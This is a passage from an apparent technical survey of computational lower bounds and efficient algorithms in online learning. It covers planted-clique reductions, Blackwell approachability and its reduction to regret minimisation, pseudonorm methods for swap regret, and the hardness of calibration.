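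The reduction turns clique detection into a game by splitting the nodes at random into $q/10$ groups. The groups are the items, and the nodes in a group are its possible labels. Each pair of groups comes up once, and the learner names one node from each and earns 1 if the two are linked. In a purely random network every learner earns about half of the maximum, because each link is present independently with probability 1/2. If there is a hidden clique, then with high probability at least 80 per cent of the groups contain one of its nodes, and naming those nodes earns at least 64 per cent of the maximum. A learner with small enough regret would then earn clearly more than half, so its earnings would reveal the clique. When $q$ is close to the square-root limit, there are about as many items as labels, and regret of order $\sqrt{nL^{\beta}T}$ with any fixed $\beta$ below 1 would be small enough.

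### Returning to a few good points

*Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) finds a similar gap when the comparator may switch up to $k$ times during the game among a small set of $m$ fixed points. Each loss $f$ is exp-concave, meaning that $e^{-af}$ is concave for some constant $a>0$. Squared prediction errors on a bounded range are an example. Against a fixed comparator, regret for such losses grows only like $d\ln T$.

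An unlimited learner can treat a fine net of $N$ points as experts, and an algorithm that Bousquet and Warmuth published in 2002 then has regret of order

$$m\ln(N/m)+k\ln m+k\ln(T/k).$$

The three terms account for learning which $m$ points matter, which of them the comparator switches to each time, and when it switches. Since $\ln N$ is of order $d\ln T$, the total is about $md+k$, up to logarithms. But the net can have about $10^{630}$ points in 100 dimensions over a million rounds.

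The best known fast algorithm runs copies of a standard method that start at different times, and gives more weight to copies that have done well. Its regret is about $d$ on each stretch between switches, or about $dk$ in total. When the comparator returns to an earlier point, the algorithm incurs the full regret of learning that point again.

| Learner | Order of regret | $d=100$, $k=1{,}000$, $m=2$ |
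|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time, with a net | $md+k$ | 1,200 |
| Conditional lower bound for fast learners | $(k\sqrt d)^{1-o(1)}$ | 10,000 |
| Best known fast algorithm | $dk$ | 100,000 |

These numbers ignore logarithms and constants, and the lower bound is asymptotic, so 10,000 indicates only the rough scale. By these rough figures, a fast learner has at least eight times the regret of a computationally unlimited one, and the best known fast algorithm has about 80 times the regret. The lower bound exceeds $md+k$ only if $k$ is larger than about $\sqrt d$, or more than ten switches in this example.

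### How a learner's gain would reveal a hidden clique

The lower bound rests on a version of the planted-clique conjecture for hypergraphs, where a link joins a group of several vertices instead of two. Take groups of four. A fair coin decides whether each group of four among $N$ vertices is linked, and in the planted version all groups within a hidden set of $q$ vertices are linked too. The conjecture says that no fast algorithm can tell the two versions apart if $q$ is at most $N^\beta$ for some $\beta<\tfrac12$. Assos and colleagues turn such a hypergraph into a game on the unit ball:

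1. Split the vertices into four parts. The third part has $d=q^2$ vertices, one for each coordinate of the learner's action, and the other three share the rest evenly.
2. For each pair $(i,j)$ from the first two parts, play a block of rounds, one for every $\ell$ in the third part and $v$ in the fourth.
3. In each round, let $Y=1$ if $i$, $j$, $\ell$ and $v$ are linked and $Y=-1$ if not. The learner's loss is $\frac18(x_\ell-Y)^2$.

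The learner is in effect predicting $Y$ with coordinate $\ell$ of its action. Playing the origin always gives a loss of $\frac18$. Playing the value $b$ instead reduces the loss by $\frac{bY}4-\frac{b^2}8$.

If there is no clique, $Y$ is a fresh coin toss and the expected gain is $-b^2/8$. A large total gain is also very unlikely. The average of $e^{\text{gain}}$ over the toss is $e^{-b^2/8}\cosh(b/4)$, which is at most $e^{-b^2/8+b^2/32}\le1$. Applying this bound round after round gives $\mathbb E\,e^G\le1$ for the total gain $G$, so $G$ reaches $z$ with probability at most $e^{-z}$, however long the game lasts.

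If there is a clique, $Y$ is biased in the rounds where $i$, $j$ and $\ell$ all belong to it. In those rounds, $Y$ is 1 for every $v$ in the clique and a coin toss for the others, so its average is about $q/N$. A comparator built from the clique plays $q/(2N)$ on the clique's coordinates in blocks where $i$ and $j$ are in the clique, and the origin in all other blocks. It uses two points and makes on the order of $q^2$ switches, so $k$ is of the same order as $d$.

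This comparator is active in about $q^2$ blocks, each with about $q^3/N$ clique coordinates, and it gains about $q^2/N$ on each coordinate per block. Its total advantage over the origin is

$$q^2\cdot\frac{q^3}{N}\cdot\frac{q^2}{N}=\frac{q^7}{N^2},$$

up to constants. When $q$ is close to $\sqrt N$, this is close to $q^3$, which is $k\sqrt d$.

The learner's gain over the origin equals the comparator's advantage minus the learner's regret. If the regret were at most a quarter of the advantage, the learner's expected gain would be at least three quarters of the advantage. One could then contradict the conjecture with a fast test that runs the learner repeatedly on the same losses and reports a clique if the average gain exceeds half the advantage.

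Other ratios of $k$ to $d$ need larger groups. For $k=d^{1.5}$, as in the table, the construction uses groups of six. Three vertices set the switching pattern, one sets the coordinate and two provide repeated observations. The general theorem therefore assumes the conjecture for every group size from four up. This assumption is stronger than P differing from NP, because it requires random instances to be hard, not just worst-case ones. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed the central idea of the reduction with a weaker bound, and the authors then strengthened the bound in further exchanges with it.

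The same paper finds no such gap for general convex losses, where a polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$ and no learner can do better. In the lower bound, the adversary divides the game into $k+1$ blocks and uses random linear losses in each, so every learner incurs regret of about $\sqrt{T/k}$ per block. For strongly convex losses, efficient and computationally unlimited learners both have regret of order $k$, up to logarithms, so there is no gap in $k$ either. These comparisons treat the size of the action set and the steepness of the losses as constants, so they leave open how the best efficient regret depends on $d$ for arbitrary pairs of sets.

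### Plain online linear optimisation

No conditional lower bound seems to exist for online linear optimisation with a fixed benchmark and sets that have efficient oracles. The labelling game comes closest, since its payoffs are linear, but its action set has no efficient linear optimisation oracle unless P equals NP. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) instead studies how many rounds learners need to reach a correlated equilibrium when they play each other. Its bounds cover a specific family of algorithms based on semidefinite programming.

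Hidden-clique arguments don't extend to this setting, for a reason that none of these papers gives. Both reductions compare a random sequence of losses with one whose hidden pattern gives the benchmark a large advantage. To show that efficient algorithms must have substantially more regret, that advantage must be much larger than $V_T$, the regret that a learner with unlimited computation can guarantee. But if the losses are linear and the benchmark is fixed, one call to the linear optimisation oracle computes the benchmark's gain. On a random sequence with mean zero, the expected gain is at most $V_T$, by the random-walk bound. With the hidden pattern, it is far larger. One oracle call would therefore be enough to detect the pattern, so detecting it can't be a hard problem. Hidden cliques work in the two games above because computing the benchmark is hard. A lower bound for plain online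 linear optimisation would need a different kind of argument.

For action sets that are symmetric about the origin, efficient algorithms can get within a factor of order $d$ of the best possible regret. Known algorithms can find, in polynomial time, an ellipsoid inside the action set that contains the whole set when enlarged by a factor of about $d$. FTRL with this ellipsoid's squared norm as the regularizer has regret of at most about $dH\sqrt T$, where $H$ is the most that any action can gain from a single loss vector. A coin-tossing adversary, as in the spiked-ball example, forces regret of about $0.8H\sqrt T$ on any algorithm.

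## How is approachability turned into online linear optimisation, and what is lost?

Nobody has ruled out a fast, near-optimal algorithm for plain online linear optimisation. Such an algorithm would also solve approachability problems, because any low-regret algorithm can be converted into one that steers an average payoff into a target set. But the converted algorithm's guarantee can be far worse than the best possible one.

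### Blackwell's own algorithm

For a finite list of constraints, Blackwell's strategy weights each constraint by its total violation so far. For a general convex target set $S$, the same idea is geometric. Let $a$ be the average payoff before the current round. If $a$ lies in $S$, the learner may play anything. Otherwise:

1. Find the point $q$ of $S$ nearest to $a$.
2. Take the half-space that contains $S$ and whose boundary passes through $q$ at right angles to the line from $q$ to $a$.
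3. Play an action whose payoff lands in that half-space whatever the adversary does.

Blackwell's condition guarantees that a suitable action exists for step 3, and the half-space oracle finds it. When both players have finitely many actions, finding it means solving a linear program, as Shimkin (2016) points out in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*.

The proof that the average approaches $S$ is the same as for a finite list of constraints, except that the vector from $q$ to $a$, multiplied by the number of rounds played, replaces the weights. The squared length of this scaled vector grows by at most $|v-q|^2$ per round, where $v$ is the new payoff. Step 3 makes the angle at $q$ between $a$ and $v$ at least a right angle, so $|v-q|\le|v-a|$, which is at most $2L$ if no payoff is longer than $L$. After $T$ rounds the distance from $S$ is therefore at most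 $2L/\sqrt T$. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* extends this proof to a half-space oracle that makes errors. If the oracle answers wrongly in $m$ rounds, the bound becomes $\sqrt{1+2m}$ times larger.

In the diagonal game, where the payoff is $(x,y)$ and the target is $x=y$, suppose the average payoff is $(0.2, 0.6)$. The nearest target point is $(0.4, 0.4)$, and only $x=1$ keeps the next payoff on the correct side of the diagonal for every $y$. The algorithm plays $x=1$ when the total of $x$ is below the total of $y$ and $x=0$ when it is above, so the totals never differ by more than 1. After 10,000 rounds the average is within 0.00007 of the diagonal, while the general bound guarantees only 0.028. A guarantee of order $1/\sqrt T$ for all problems can therefore be very loose for a particular one.

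### The reduction to regret

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and No-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, let an arbitrary regret-minimising algorithm choose the half-spaces. Dann and colleagues restate their method for an approachability instance with action set $P$, loss set $L$ and convex constraint set $U$. In each round:

1. A regret learner picks a mixture of constraints $u_t$ from $U$.
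2. The player picks an action $p_t$ with $u_t(p_t,\ell)\le0$ for every loss $\ell$ in $L$.
3. The adversary reveals $\ell_t$.
4. The player tells the regret learner that each constraint $u$ had a loss of $-u(p_t,\ell_t)$ in this round.

The regret learner thus does well by putting weight on the constraints that the player is violating most. Its loss is linear in $u$, because the value of a mixture of constraints is the weighted average of their values. The learner is therefore playing an instance of online linear optimisation, with action set $U$ and a loss vector for each pair $(p,\ell)$, along with all averages of these vectors. We call this instance the *image* of the original problem.

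The proof takes one line. By the definition of regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=-\sum_{t}u_t(p_t,\ell_t)+\max_{u\in U}\sum_{t}u(p_t,\ell_t)=\mathrm{AppLoss}_T-\sum_{t}u_t(p_t,\ell_t)\;\ge\;\mathrm{AppLoss}_T ,$$

where the inequality holds because step 2 makes every $u_t(p_t,\ell_t)$ zero or negative.

Dann and colleagues call this reduction *weak* because it works in only one direction. An algorithm for the image gives an algorithm for the original problem with no greater loss, so the original's rate is at most the image's. A lower bound on the image's regret does not carry over to the original.

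The 2011 method first treats targets that are cones, meaning sets closed under addition and under scaling by non-negative numbers. The distance from a point $z$ to a cone is the largest value of $\langle\theta,z\rangle$ over vectors $\theta$ of length at most 1 that have no positive inner product with any point of the cone. The regret learner chooses $\theta$ from this set. For any other target, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that always equals 1 and aim for the cone generated by the lifted set. This can multiply the bound by $1+\|S\|$, where $\|S\|$ is the length of the longest vector in the target. If that length is 10, the bound can become 11 times as large.

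Shimkin removes that factor. For any closed convex set $S$, the distance from $z$ to $S$ is the maximum of $\langle w,z\rangle-h_S(w)$ over vectors $w$ of length at most 1, where $h_S(w)$ is the largest value of $\langle w,s\rangle$ over $s$ in $S$. If the regret learner plays $w$ and faces the convex loss $h_S(w)-\langle w,v_t\rangle$ for each payoff $v_t$, the average payoff's distance from $S$ after $T$ rounds is at most the learner's regret divided by $T$.

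Blackwell's algorithm is a special case. The $w$ with the smallest total past loss is the unit vector pointing from $q$ to $a$, so Blackwell's learner plays whatever would have been best so far. That strategy can fail badly in other games. It works here because adding a regulariser that depends only on the length of $w$ shortens $w$ without changing its direction, and the half-space oracle uses only the direction. The regularised learner, which has regret of order $\sqrt T$, therefore plays exactly the same actions as Blackwell's. If the target has a smooth boundary, Shimkin proves that the distance falls faster, in proportion to $(\ln T)/T$.

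The word "equivalent" in the 2011 title refers to a pair of conversions. In the other direction, Abernethy and colleagues turn any online linear optimisation problem into an approachability problem with one more dimension, and bound the average regret by $1+\|X\|$ times the distance, where $\|X\|$ is the length of the longest action. Both conversions are efficient, but converting a problem and then converting the result back doesn't return the original problem. A learner can therefore have vanishing regret in one problem and vanishing distance in the other while being far from optimal in either.

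### The cost of Euclidean distance

With $K$ experts, the 2011 reduction gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, whereas Hedge achieves order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Like Blackwell's bound, this one is weaker because it controls the Euclidean norm of the vector of positive regrets instead of the largest regret.

The largest regret can be much smaller than the Euclidean length of the vector of positive regrets. Suppose 1,024 experts have losses decided by fair coin tosses for 10,000 rounds, and the learner spreads its weight evenly. Each regret is then roughly normal with standard deviation 50. The largest is about 160, but the Euclidean length of the positive ones is about 1,130. An algorithm built to control this length is controlling something harder to keep small than the largest regret, and the standard bound on the length is 3,200.

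The fix is to change the set from which the regret learner chooses $w$. To measure distance in a given norm, the learner chooses $w$ from the unit ball of the dual norm. For the largest violation, it chooses non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, instead of non-negative vectors of Euclidean length at most 1. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* credits Perchet (2015) with an exponential-weights algorithm for the maximum norm, Shimkin (2016) with a distance formula for arbitrary norms, and Kwon (2021) with using a similar formula to derive FTRL algorithms.

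Abernethy and colleagues had already matched the norm to the problem in one application, calibration. A forecaster of yes-or-no events chooses among the probabilities 0, $\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and so on up to 1. The calibration error is a sum of absolute values, one for each possible forecast, so the regret learner plays in a cube. The half-space oracle only has to mix two neighbouring forecasts, which it finds by binary search. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the search takes about seven steps per round, and the calibration error beyond the unavoidable rounding error is of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$.

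For experts, the repaired reduction gives back Hedge. Let the regret learner hold weights $w$ that add up to 1. The player needs an action $p$ with $\langle p,\ell\rangle\le\langle w,\ell\rangle$ for every loss vector with entries between 0 and 1. Every entry of $p$ must then be at most the corresponding entry of $w$, and since both add up to 1, $p=w$. The loss reported for expert $i$ is $\ell_i-\langle p,\ell\rangle$, the expert's ordinary loss minus a number that is the same for all experts. The regret learner is therefore playing the original game, and the regret bound for 1,024 experts over 10,000 rounds is 186 instead of 3,200.

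(Keeping one weight per constraint is impractical when there are exponentially many constraints, but that affects the running time and not the rate.)

### A trivial problem with a hard image

Dann and colleagues' version of the reduction already includes this repair, because their approachability loss is the largest violation. Even so, they prove that the reduction can turn a trivial problem into a hard one.

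Take $d'$ ordinary actions and one safe action. The learner chooses a probability distribution $p$ over all $d'+1$ of them, and every action has a loss between 0 and 1. There is one constraint for each ordinary action $i$:

$$u_i(p,\ell)=\sum_{j=1}^{d'}p_j(\ell_j-\ell_i)\;\le\;0 .$$

The left side is what the learner would have saved by moving all the probability on ordinary actions to action $i$. Probability on the safe action doesn't appear in any constraint, so a learner who always plays the safe action satisfies every constraint exactly in every round, and the rate is zero.

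In the image, the regret learner chooses weights $w$ over the $d'$ constraints. Its loss is $s\langle w,\ell\rangle$ minus a term that doesn't depend on $w$ and so doesn't affect regret, where $s$ is the total probability that $p$ puts on ordinary actions. The image's loss set contains a vector for every pair $(p,\ell)$, so the adversary can choose $p$ as well as $\ell$. Dann and colleagues let it fix $p$ as the uniform distribution over ordinary actions, which makes $s=1$. The problem is then the experts problem with $d'$ experts, whose regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T\ln d'}$.

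With $d'=1{,}024$ and $T=10{,}000$, the original problem has a loss of 0. For the online linear optimisation problem it is turned into, Hedge guarantees at most 186, and no algorithm can guarantee much less than 160.

The two problems are not equivalent even under a weaker notion that lets their losses differ by a constant factor $c$, because the original's loss is zero and the image's is not. Knowing the image's exact rate therefore doesn't show that the original can be solved perfectly.

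The result of running the reduction on this problem depends on the half-space oracle. By the same argument as for experts, the valid answers to the weights $w$ are exactly the mixtures that put probability $s$ on the ordinary actions, in proportion to $w$, and $1-s$ on the safe action, for any $s$ between 0 and 1. The approachability loss is zero if the oracle always returns the safe action. But an oracle that always returns $w$ turns the player into an ordinary experts learner, and an adversary can then force a loss of about 160.

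The oracle's definition doesn't favour either answer. Asking for the action that satisfies the combined constraint by the widest margin wouldn't help, because the constraint's value is exactly zero for every valid answer. The regret bound of 186 holds for both oracles, and a learner who looked only at the image would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

### Is the example degenerate?

Dann and colleagues anticipate the objection that a problem with a perfect action isn't a serious test, so their second construction replaces the safe action with an easy experts problem. The actions form two groups, of sizes $d_1$ and $d_2$. The constraints for the second group are the same as before, and those for the first measure regret within that group, scaled by a small number $\varepsilon$. No action is perfect, but the learner can ignore the second group and run Hedge on the first, which gives a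 rate of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln d_1}$. In the image, the adversary can put all of $p$ on the second group, so the rate is at least of order $\sqrt{\ln d_2}$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

For example, let the first group have 2 actions, the second 1,024, and let $\varepsilon=0.01$. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge on the first group has regret at most 59, which counts as 0.59 when multiplied by $\varepsilon$. The image has regret of about 160 or more, at least 270 times as much. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 multiplies the ratio by 10, so for every constant $c$ there is an instance for which the reduction is worse than $c$-approximate.

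The gap also appears in the diagonal game, which was not designed to produce one. No fixed action is safe in this game, since the adversary can always choose a different $y$. The mixtures of its two constraints have the form $w(x-y)$ with $w$ between $-1$ and 1. In the image, the adversary can make $x-y$ any number between $-1$ and 1, so the image is the one-dimensional game in which actions and losses both range from $-1$ to 1. Its value is the average distance of a random walk from the origin, which is about 80 after 10,000 rounds. In the original game, Blackwell's algorithm keeps the loss at 1 or less.

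The diagonal game is easy because the player's action responds to the direction $w$ that the regret learner picks. When $w$ is positive, the player chooses $x=0$, so $x-y$ can't be positive. After the reduction to online linear optimisation, the adversary is much stronger because it can toss a coin between $x-y=1$ and $x-y=-1$. Forbidding the losses that can't occur in the original game would restore the player's advantage, but the allowed losses would then depend on the learner's current action, and the game would no longer be online linear optimisation. Keeping the rate requires a tight reduction, which preserves the worst-case loss in both directions.

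### Gradient equilibrium

In June 2026, *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* added gradient equilibrium to the list of problems equivalent to approachability. In each round, the learner picks a point, sees the gradient of a loss function there, and tries to drive the average gradient to zero. If the loss is half the squared error of a forecast, the gradient is the forecast error, so an average of zero means the forecasts are unbiased in the long run.

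Gradient equilibrium is an approachability problem in which the payoffs are negative gradients and the target is the single point zero, so one direction of the equivalence is immediate. In the other direction, an algorithm for gradient equilibrium picks a point that determines the half-space, and the half-space oracle picks the action. The algorithm then receives the negative payoff as its gradient, plus a correction if its point was outside the set of useful directions. If the target is a cone and payoffs have length at most $L$, the distance from the target is at most the algorithm's guaranteed error for gradients of length up to $3L$.

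The reduction preserves the order of a worst-case guarantee. An algorithm with average error of order $1/\sqrt T$ for all bounded problems becomes one with average Euclidean distance of order $1/\sqrt T$ for all bounded problems. The reduction doesn't always preserve the best rate for an individual instance, as the safe-action problem again shows. If the half-space oracle returns $w$, the gradients contain the regrets of an experts problem, and no algorithm can keep them as small as the original problem allows.

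One improvement over the 2011 reduction is that the gradients already include the oracle's answers, so the adversary chooses $\ell$ but not $p$. If the oracle returns the safe action, every gradient is zero apart from the corrections, and the learner can reach zero error by staying inside the set of useful directions.

The same paper explains why converting regret into approachability needs an extra dimension. Gradient descent solves every one-dimensional gradient equilibrium problem that satisfies the paper's conditions with average error of order $1/T$. In one-dimensional online linear optimisation, however, no learner can guarantee average regret below order $1/\sqrt T$. A general conversion of regret problems into approachability problems of the same dimension would therefore contradict this lower bound.

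## When can an approachability algorithm run in polynomial time?

Under the reduction to online linear optimisation, the learner updates a mixture of constraints in each round and then finds an action that satisfies the mixture. A few thousand constraints are manageable because Hedge can keep a weight for each. For example, a decision policy that must treat 100 groups of people alike has one constraint for each ordered pair of groups, or 9,900 in total. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* uses Hedge this way in reinforcement learning, where the half-space oracle is an ordinary planning algorithm that finds the best policy for one weighted combination of losses. The largest violation shrinks like $\sqrt{(\ln d)/T}$ for $d$ constraints. Earlier methods controlled the Euclidean distance and had a rate of $\sqrt{d/T}$, which is about 33 times larger for $d=9{,}900$.

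Swap regret has far too many constraints for this. It has one constraint for each rule that assigns a replacement to every action, so $K$ actions give $K^K$ constraints, which is $10^{10}$ for ten actions and about $10^{26}$ for twenty.

### Storing products instead of constraints

Every constraint is linear in the action and in the loss separately, so its value depends only on the products $p_i\ell_j$. If actions have $n$ coordinates and losses have $m$, there are $nm$ products, or 100 for swap regret with ten actions. The learner can add them up over the rounds in a table $G_{ij}=\sum_t p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,j}$. For swap regret, $G_{ij}$ is the loss that action $j$ would have had on the probability the learner placed on action $i$. Hence

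$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(G_{ii}-\min_j G_{ij}\Big),$$

and ten minimisations over ten numbers replace a maximum over $10^{10}$ rules.

The pseudonorm paper turns this observation into a general method. Let $v_u$ be the vector of coefficients that constraint $u$ puts on the $nm$ products, and define

$$f(x)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_u\,\langle v_u,x\rangle\Big\}.$$

At the table of totals, $f$ equals the approachability loss, or zero if the loss is negative. It is a one-sided norm, or pseudonorm, meaning that it satisfies the triangle inequality and $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for $c>0$, but $f(x)$ and $f(-x)$ can differ. They can differ here because only exceeding a limit counts as a violation. The *dual set* of $f$ consists of all vectors $\theta$ with $\langle\theta,x\rangle\le f(x)$ for all $x$. It is the convex hull of the coefficient vectors and the origin.

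The learner applies the reduction of the previous section in these coordinates. The regret learner runs online linear optimisation over the dual set, with the negated table of products $-p_{t,i}\ell_{t,j}$ as its loss vector in round $t$, and its regret again bounds the approachability loss. The advantage is that it works in $nm$ dimensions however many constraints there are. If all entries and coefficients are at most 1 in size, FTRL with a quadratic regulariser keeps the average violation to order $nm/\sqrt T$. A sharper bound replaces $nm$ with the product of the greatest lengths of the coefficient vectors, the actions and the losses. This gives a total swap regret of order $K\sqrt T$ instead of $K^2\sqrt T$.

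The number of constraints can even be infinite. In the paper's toy example, the learner picks a point of the unit ball in $n$ dimensions and competes with every rotation and reflection of its own sequence of actions. The method bounds this regret by $\sqrt T$ times a power of $n$. But a learner who always plays the origin has zero regret, because rotations and reflections leave the origin fixed. So a fast algorithm for a huge set of constraints can still be far from the best rate for that instance, as in the safe-action example.

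### What the learner must be able to compute

The paper proves that each round takes time polynomial in $n$ and $m$ under three conditions:

- The losses are non-negative, and the loss set contains a positive multiple of every unit vector.
- The learner has a separation oracle for the action set.
- The learner can compute the regret of any transcript, meaning the largest total violation over a given list of actions and losses with non-negative weights.

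The first condition reduces the half-space oracle's task to $m$ linear inequalities, one per unit vector. The second condition lets a cutting-plane method find an action that satisfies them.

The third condition lets the regret learner test whether $\theta$ lies in the dual set by comparing $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with $f(x)$. The regret oracle computes $f(x)$ only if $x$ could be the table of some transcript. The paper therefore enlarges the dual set to include every $\theta$ that passes the comparison for all such tables. The enlarged set can be unbounded, but FTRL with the quadratic regulariser never plays a point whose distance from the origin exceeds the diameter of the original set, so the regret bound still holds.

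For swap regret, the formula above is the regret oracle. The paper calls it "hard to imagine" that a learner could efficiently minimise a regret it can't compute.

### The maximum-entropy regulariser

Hedge with one weight per constraint has a bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln d}$ for $d$ constraints, which is better than the quadratic regulariser's. The pseudonorm paper shows how to reproduce Hedge's play in $nm$ dimensions. The player's action depends only on the average coefficient vector $\theta$, and many distributions over the constraints have the same $\theta$. So the regulariser at $\theta$ can be defined as minus the largest entropy of any distribution whose average is $\theta$. FTRL with this regulariser picks the same average as Hedge.

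The question is whether the largest entropy is easy to compute. For swap regret, the average rule is a $K\times K$ table $Q$, where $Q_{ij}$ is the probability of replacing action $i$ with action $j$. The distribution with the most entropy chooses the replacement for each action independently, so its entropy is the sum of the entropies of the rows. Minimising past losses plus $\frac1\eta\sum_{ij}Q_{ij}\ln Q_{ij}$ gives

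$$Q_{ij}\ \propto\ e^{-\eta\,G_{ij}} .$$

The regret learner is therefore running $K$ copies of Hedge, one for each row of the table.

The half-space oracle must then find an action $p$ whose loss is at most that of the mixed action $pQ$ under every loss vector. Since both are probability distributions, they must be equal. If $Q$ moves 30 per cent of the probability on A to B and 10 per cent of the probability on B to A, the player follows A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, so that the two flows cancel. In general, the oracle finds $p$ by solving $K$ linear equations. Blum and Mansour published an algorithm with the same structure in 2007, without using approachability.

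Subtracting ½ from all losses, as in the first section, gives these bounds:

| Method | Numbers stored, $K=10$ | Bound, $K=10$ | Bound, $K=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge over all rules | $10^{10}$ | $3.4\sqrt T$ | $60\sqrt T$ |
| Quadratic regulariser | 100 | $4.7\sqrt T$ | $512\sqrt T$ |
| Maximum entropy | 100 | $3.4\sqrt T$ | $60\sqrt T$ |

The order of the entropy bound, $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, is the best possible for swap regret.

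### Players with private information

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that the others don't see, such as a bidder's valuation in an auction. With $C$ types and $K$ actions, a strategy assigns a distribution over actions to each type. Bayesian swap regret compares the learner with rules in which type $c$ pretends to be some type $\kappa(c)$ and then replaces each recommended action $i$ with an action $\pi_c(i)$. If all players keep this regret low, their joint play converges to a Bayesian correlated equilibrium.

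There are $C^CK^{KC}$ such rules, or about $3\times10^{31}$ for three types and ten actions. An earlier algorithm had low regret but had to solve a system of quadratic equations in each round, with no guarantee that this is fast. The pseudonorm method only has to compute the regret of a transcript. It can do this with small nested maximisations that find the best type for each type to imitate and the best replacement for each recommended action. This gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $KC\sqrt T$, within a factor of about $\sqrt{KC}$ of the best possible.

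The paper leaves open whether one can compute the maximum-entropy regulariser quickly here too. A short argument shows that one can. The average rule fixes, for each type $c$, the joint probabilities of $\kappa(c)$ and each single replacement $\pi_c(i)$. Any distribution with those probabilities has entropy at most

$$\sum_{c}\Big[H\big(\kappa(c)\big)+\sum_{i}H\big(\pi_c(i)\mid\kappa(c)\big)\Big],$$

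where $H$ is the entropy and the second term conditions on the imitated type. A distribution that draws $\kappa(c)$ first and then draws each replacement independently reaches this bound. The formula involves only $C^2K^2$ probabilities, or 900 in the example, and has the same form as the dilated entropy for game trees. The player's action again solves a system of linear equations. So a fast algorithm can match the regret of Hedge over all the rules, which is of order $\sqrt{T(C\ln C+KC\ln K)}$.

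### Deciding whether a target can be reached

Blackwell's condition holds automatically in regret problems, but it must be checked for an arbitrary game and target. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009) prove in *Approachability in repeated games* that checking it is NP-hard, even when both players have finitely many actions and the target is a single point.

When the target is the origin, the learner can't approach it if and only if there are a direction $g$ and a mixed action $q$ of the adversary such that, whatever the learner plays, its expected payoff against $q$ has a positive inner product with $g$. Linear programming can find $q$ if $g$ is fixed, or $g$ if $q$ is fixed. But when both are unknown, the inequalities contain products of their entries, so they are no longer linear.

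Mannor and Tsitsiklis use these products to encode 3-satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of three-part "or" clauses can all be true at once. The direction $g$ has two entries for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The adversary's inequalities force at least one entry of each pair below a third of the average total per pair. Each clause requires its three entries to add up to more than that average. An assignment that satisfies all clauses gives a solution with entries of 10 for the chosen truth values and 1 for the others. The average total per pair is then 11, and a clause with one true part adds up to 12. If every part of a clause were false, each of its three entries would be less than a third of the average, so their sum would be too small.

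They also give an approximate test for rewards with a fixed number $k$ of coordinates. It covers the unit ball with a net of directions and solves one linear programme per direction. For a tolerance of 0.01, this takes on the order of $10^6$ linear programmes if $k=3$, but $10^{40}$ if $k=20$.

A learner can play without knowing whether the target is approachable. Blackwell's algorithm uses one direction per round, and checking a single direction is easy. As long as the half-space oracle finds a suitable action, the average payoff moves towards the target, even if a cleverer adversary could have prevented it. If the oracle fails in some round, that round's direction proves that the target is not approachable.

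### Calibration

Calibration satisfies Blackwell's condition, because a forecaster who knew the distribution of the next outcome could announce it, but it can still be hard. For yes-or-no events, the 2011 reduction gives a fast algorithm. In *Does an Efficient Calibrated Forecasting Strategy Exist?*, Abernethy and Mannor (2011) asked whether a fast algorithm exists for more than two outcomes.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, give a negative answer for a smooth version of calibration. They divide the set of forecasts into small cells of diameter at most $\varepsilon$. Each forecast counts towards the corners of its cell, with more weight on the nearer ones. The calibration error adds up, over all corners, the weighted gap between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose some forecaster achieved an error of $\varepsilon^c$ at every precision $\varepsilon$, for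 a constant $c>0$, in total time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of outcomes $d$. Fast randomised algorithms could then find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games, which most researchers believe is impossible. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone.)

The reduction makes the forecaster predict both players' moves:

1. The forecaster announces a distribution $p_t$ over pairs of moves.
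2. Each player chooses a nearly best reply to the forecast of the other's move.
3. The algorithm draws a pair of moves from these replies and gives it to the forecaster as the outcome.

After many rounds, the algorithm picks a random round and a corner $p$ near that round's forecast, and outputs the two replies to $p$. If replies change smoothly with the forecast, the moves come from roughly the same two replies whenever the forecast is near $p$. Calibration then requires $p$ to be close to the distribution of those replies, so each player's reply is nearly optimal against the other's.

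An exact best reply can jump when the forecast changes slightly, so Hazan and Kakade average it over all forecasts in a small cube of radius $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. This gives an equilibrium up to an error of $22\,d\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$ plus four times the calibration error. With $d = 10$ moves per player, the first term is below 0.1 only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-10}$. Their theorem therefore applies to very accurate forecasts and leaves open what a forecaster can do at a fixed accuracy.

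Later work studied how many rounds are needed for ordinary calibration, which measures error separately for each forecast value and lets the forecaster randomise. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gives a forecaster whose required number of rounds is polynomial in $d$ for each fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$, but exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. It also proves that, even with unlimited computing time, no forecaster can guarantee a calibration error after $T$ rounds of at most a polynomial in $d$ times $T^{1-\delta}$, for any constant $\delta>0$ independent of $d$.

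*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves a lower bound of $\exp(c\min\{d^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\})$ rounds for some constant $c$. The minimum reaches 10 only when $d$ is at least $10^{14}$ and $\varepsilon$ is at most $10^{-6}$, so the bound gives little information about problems of practical size.

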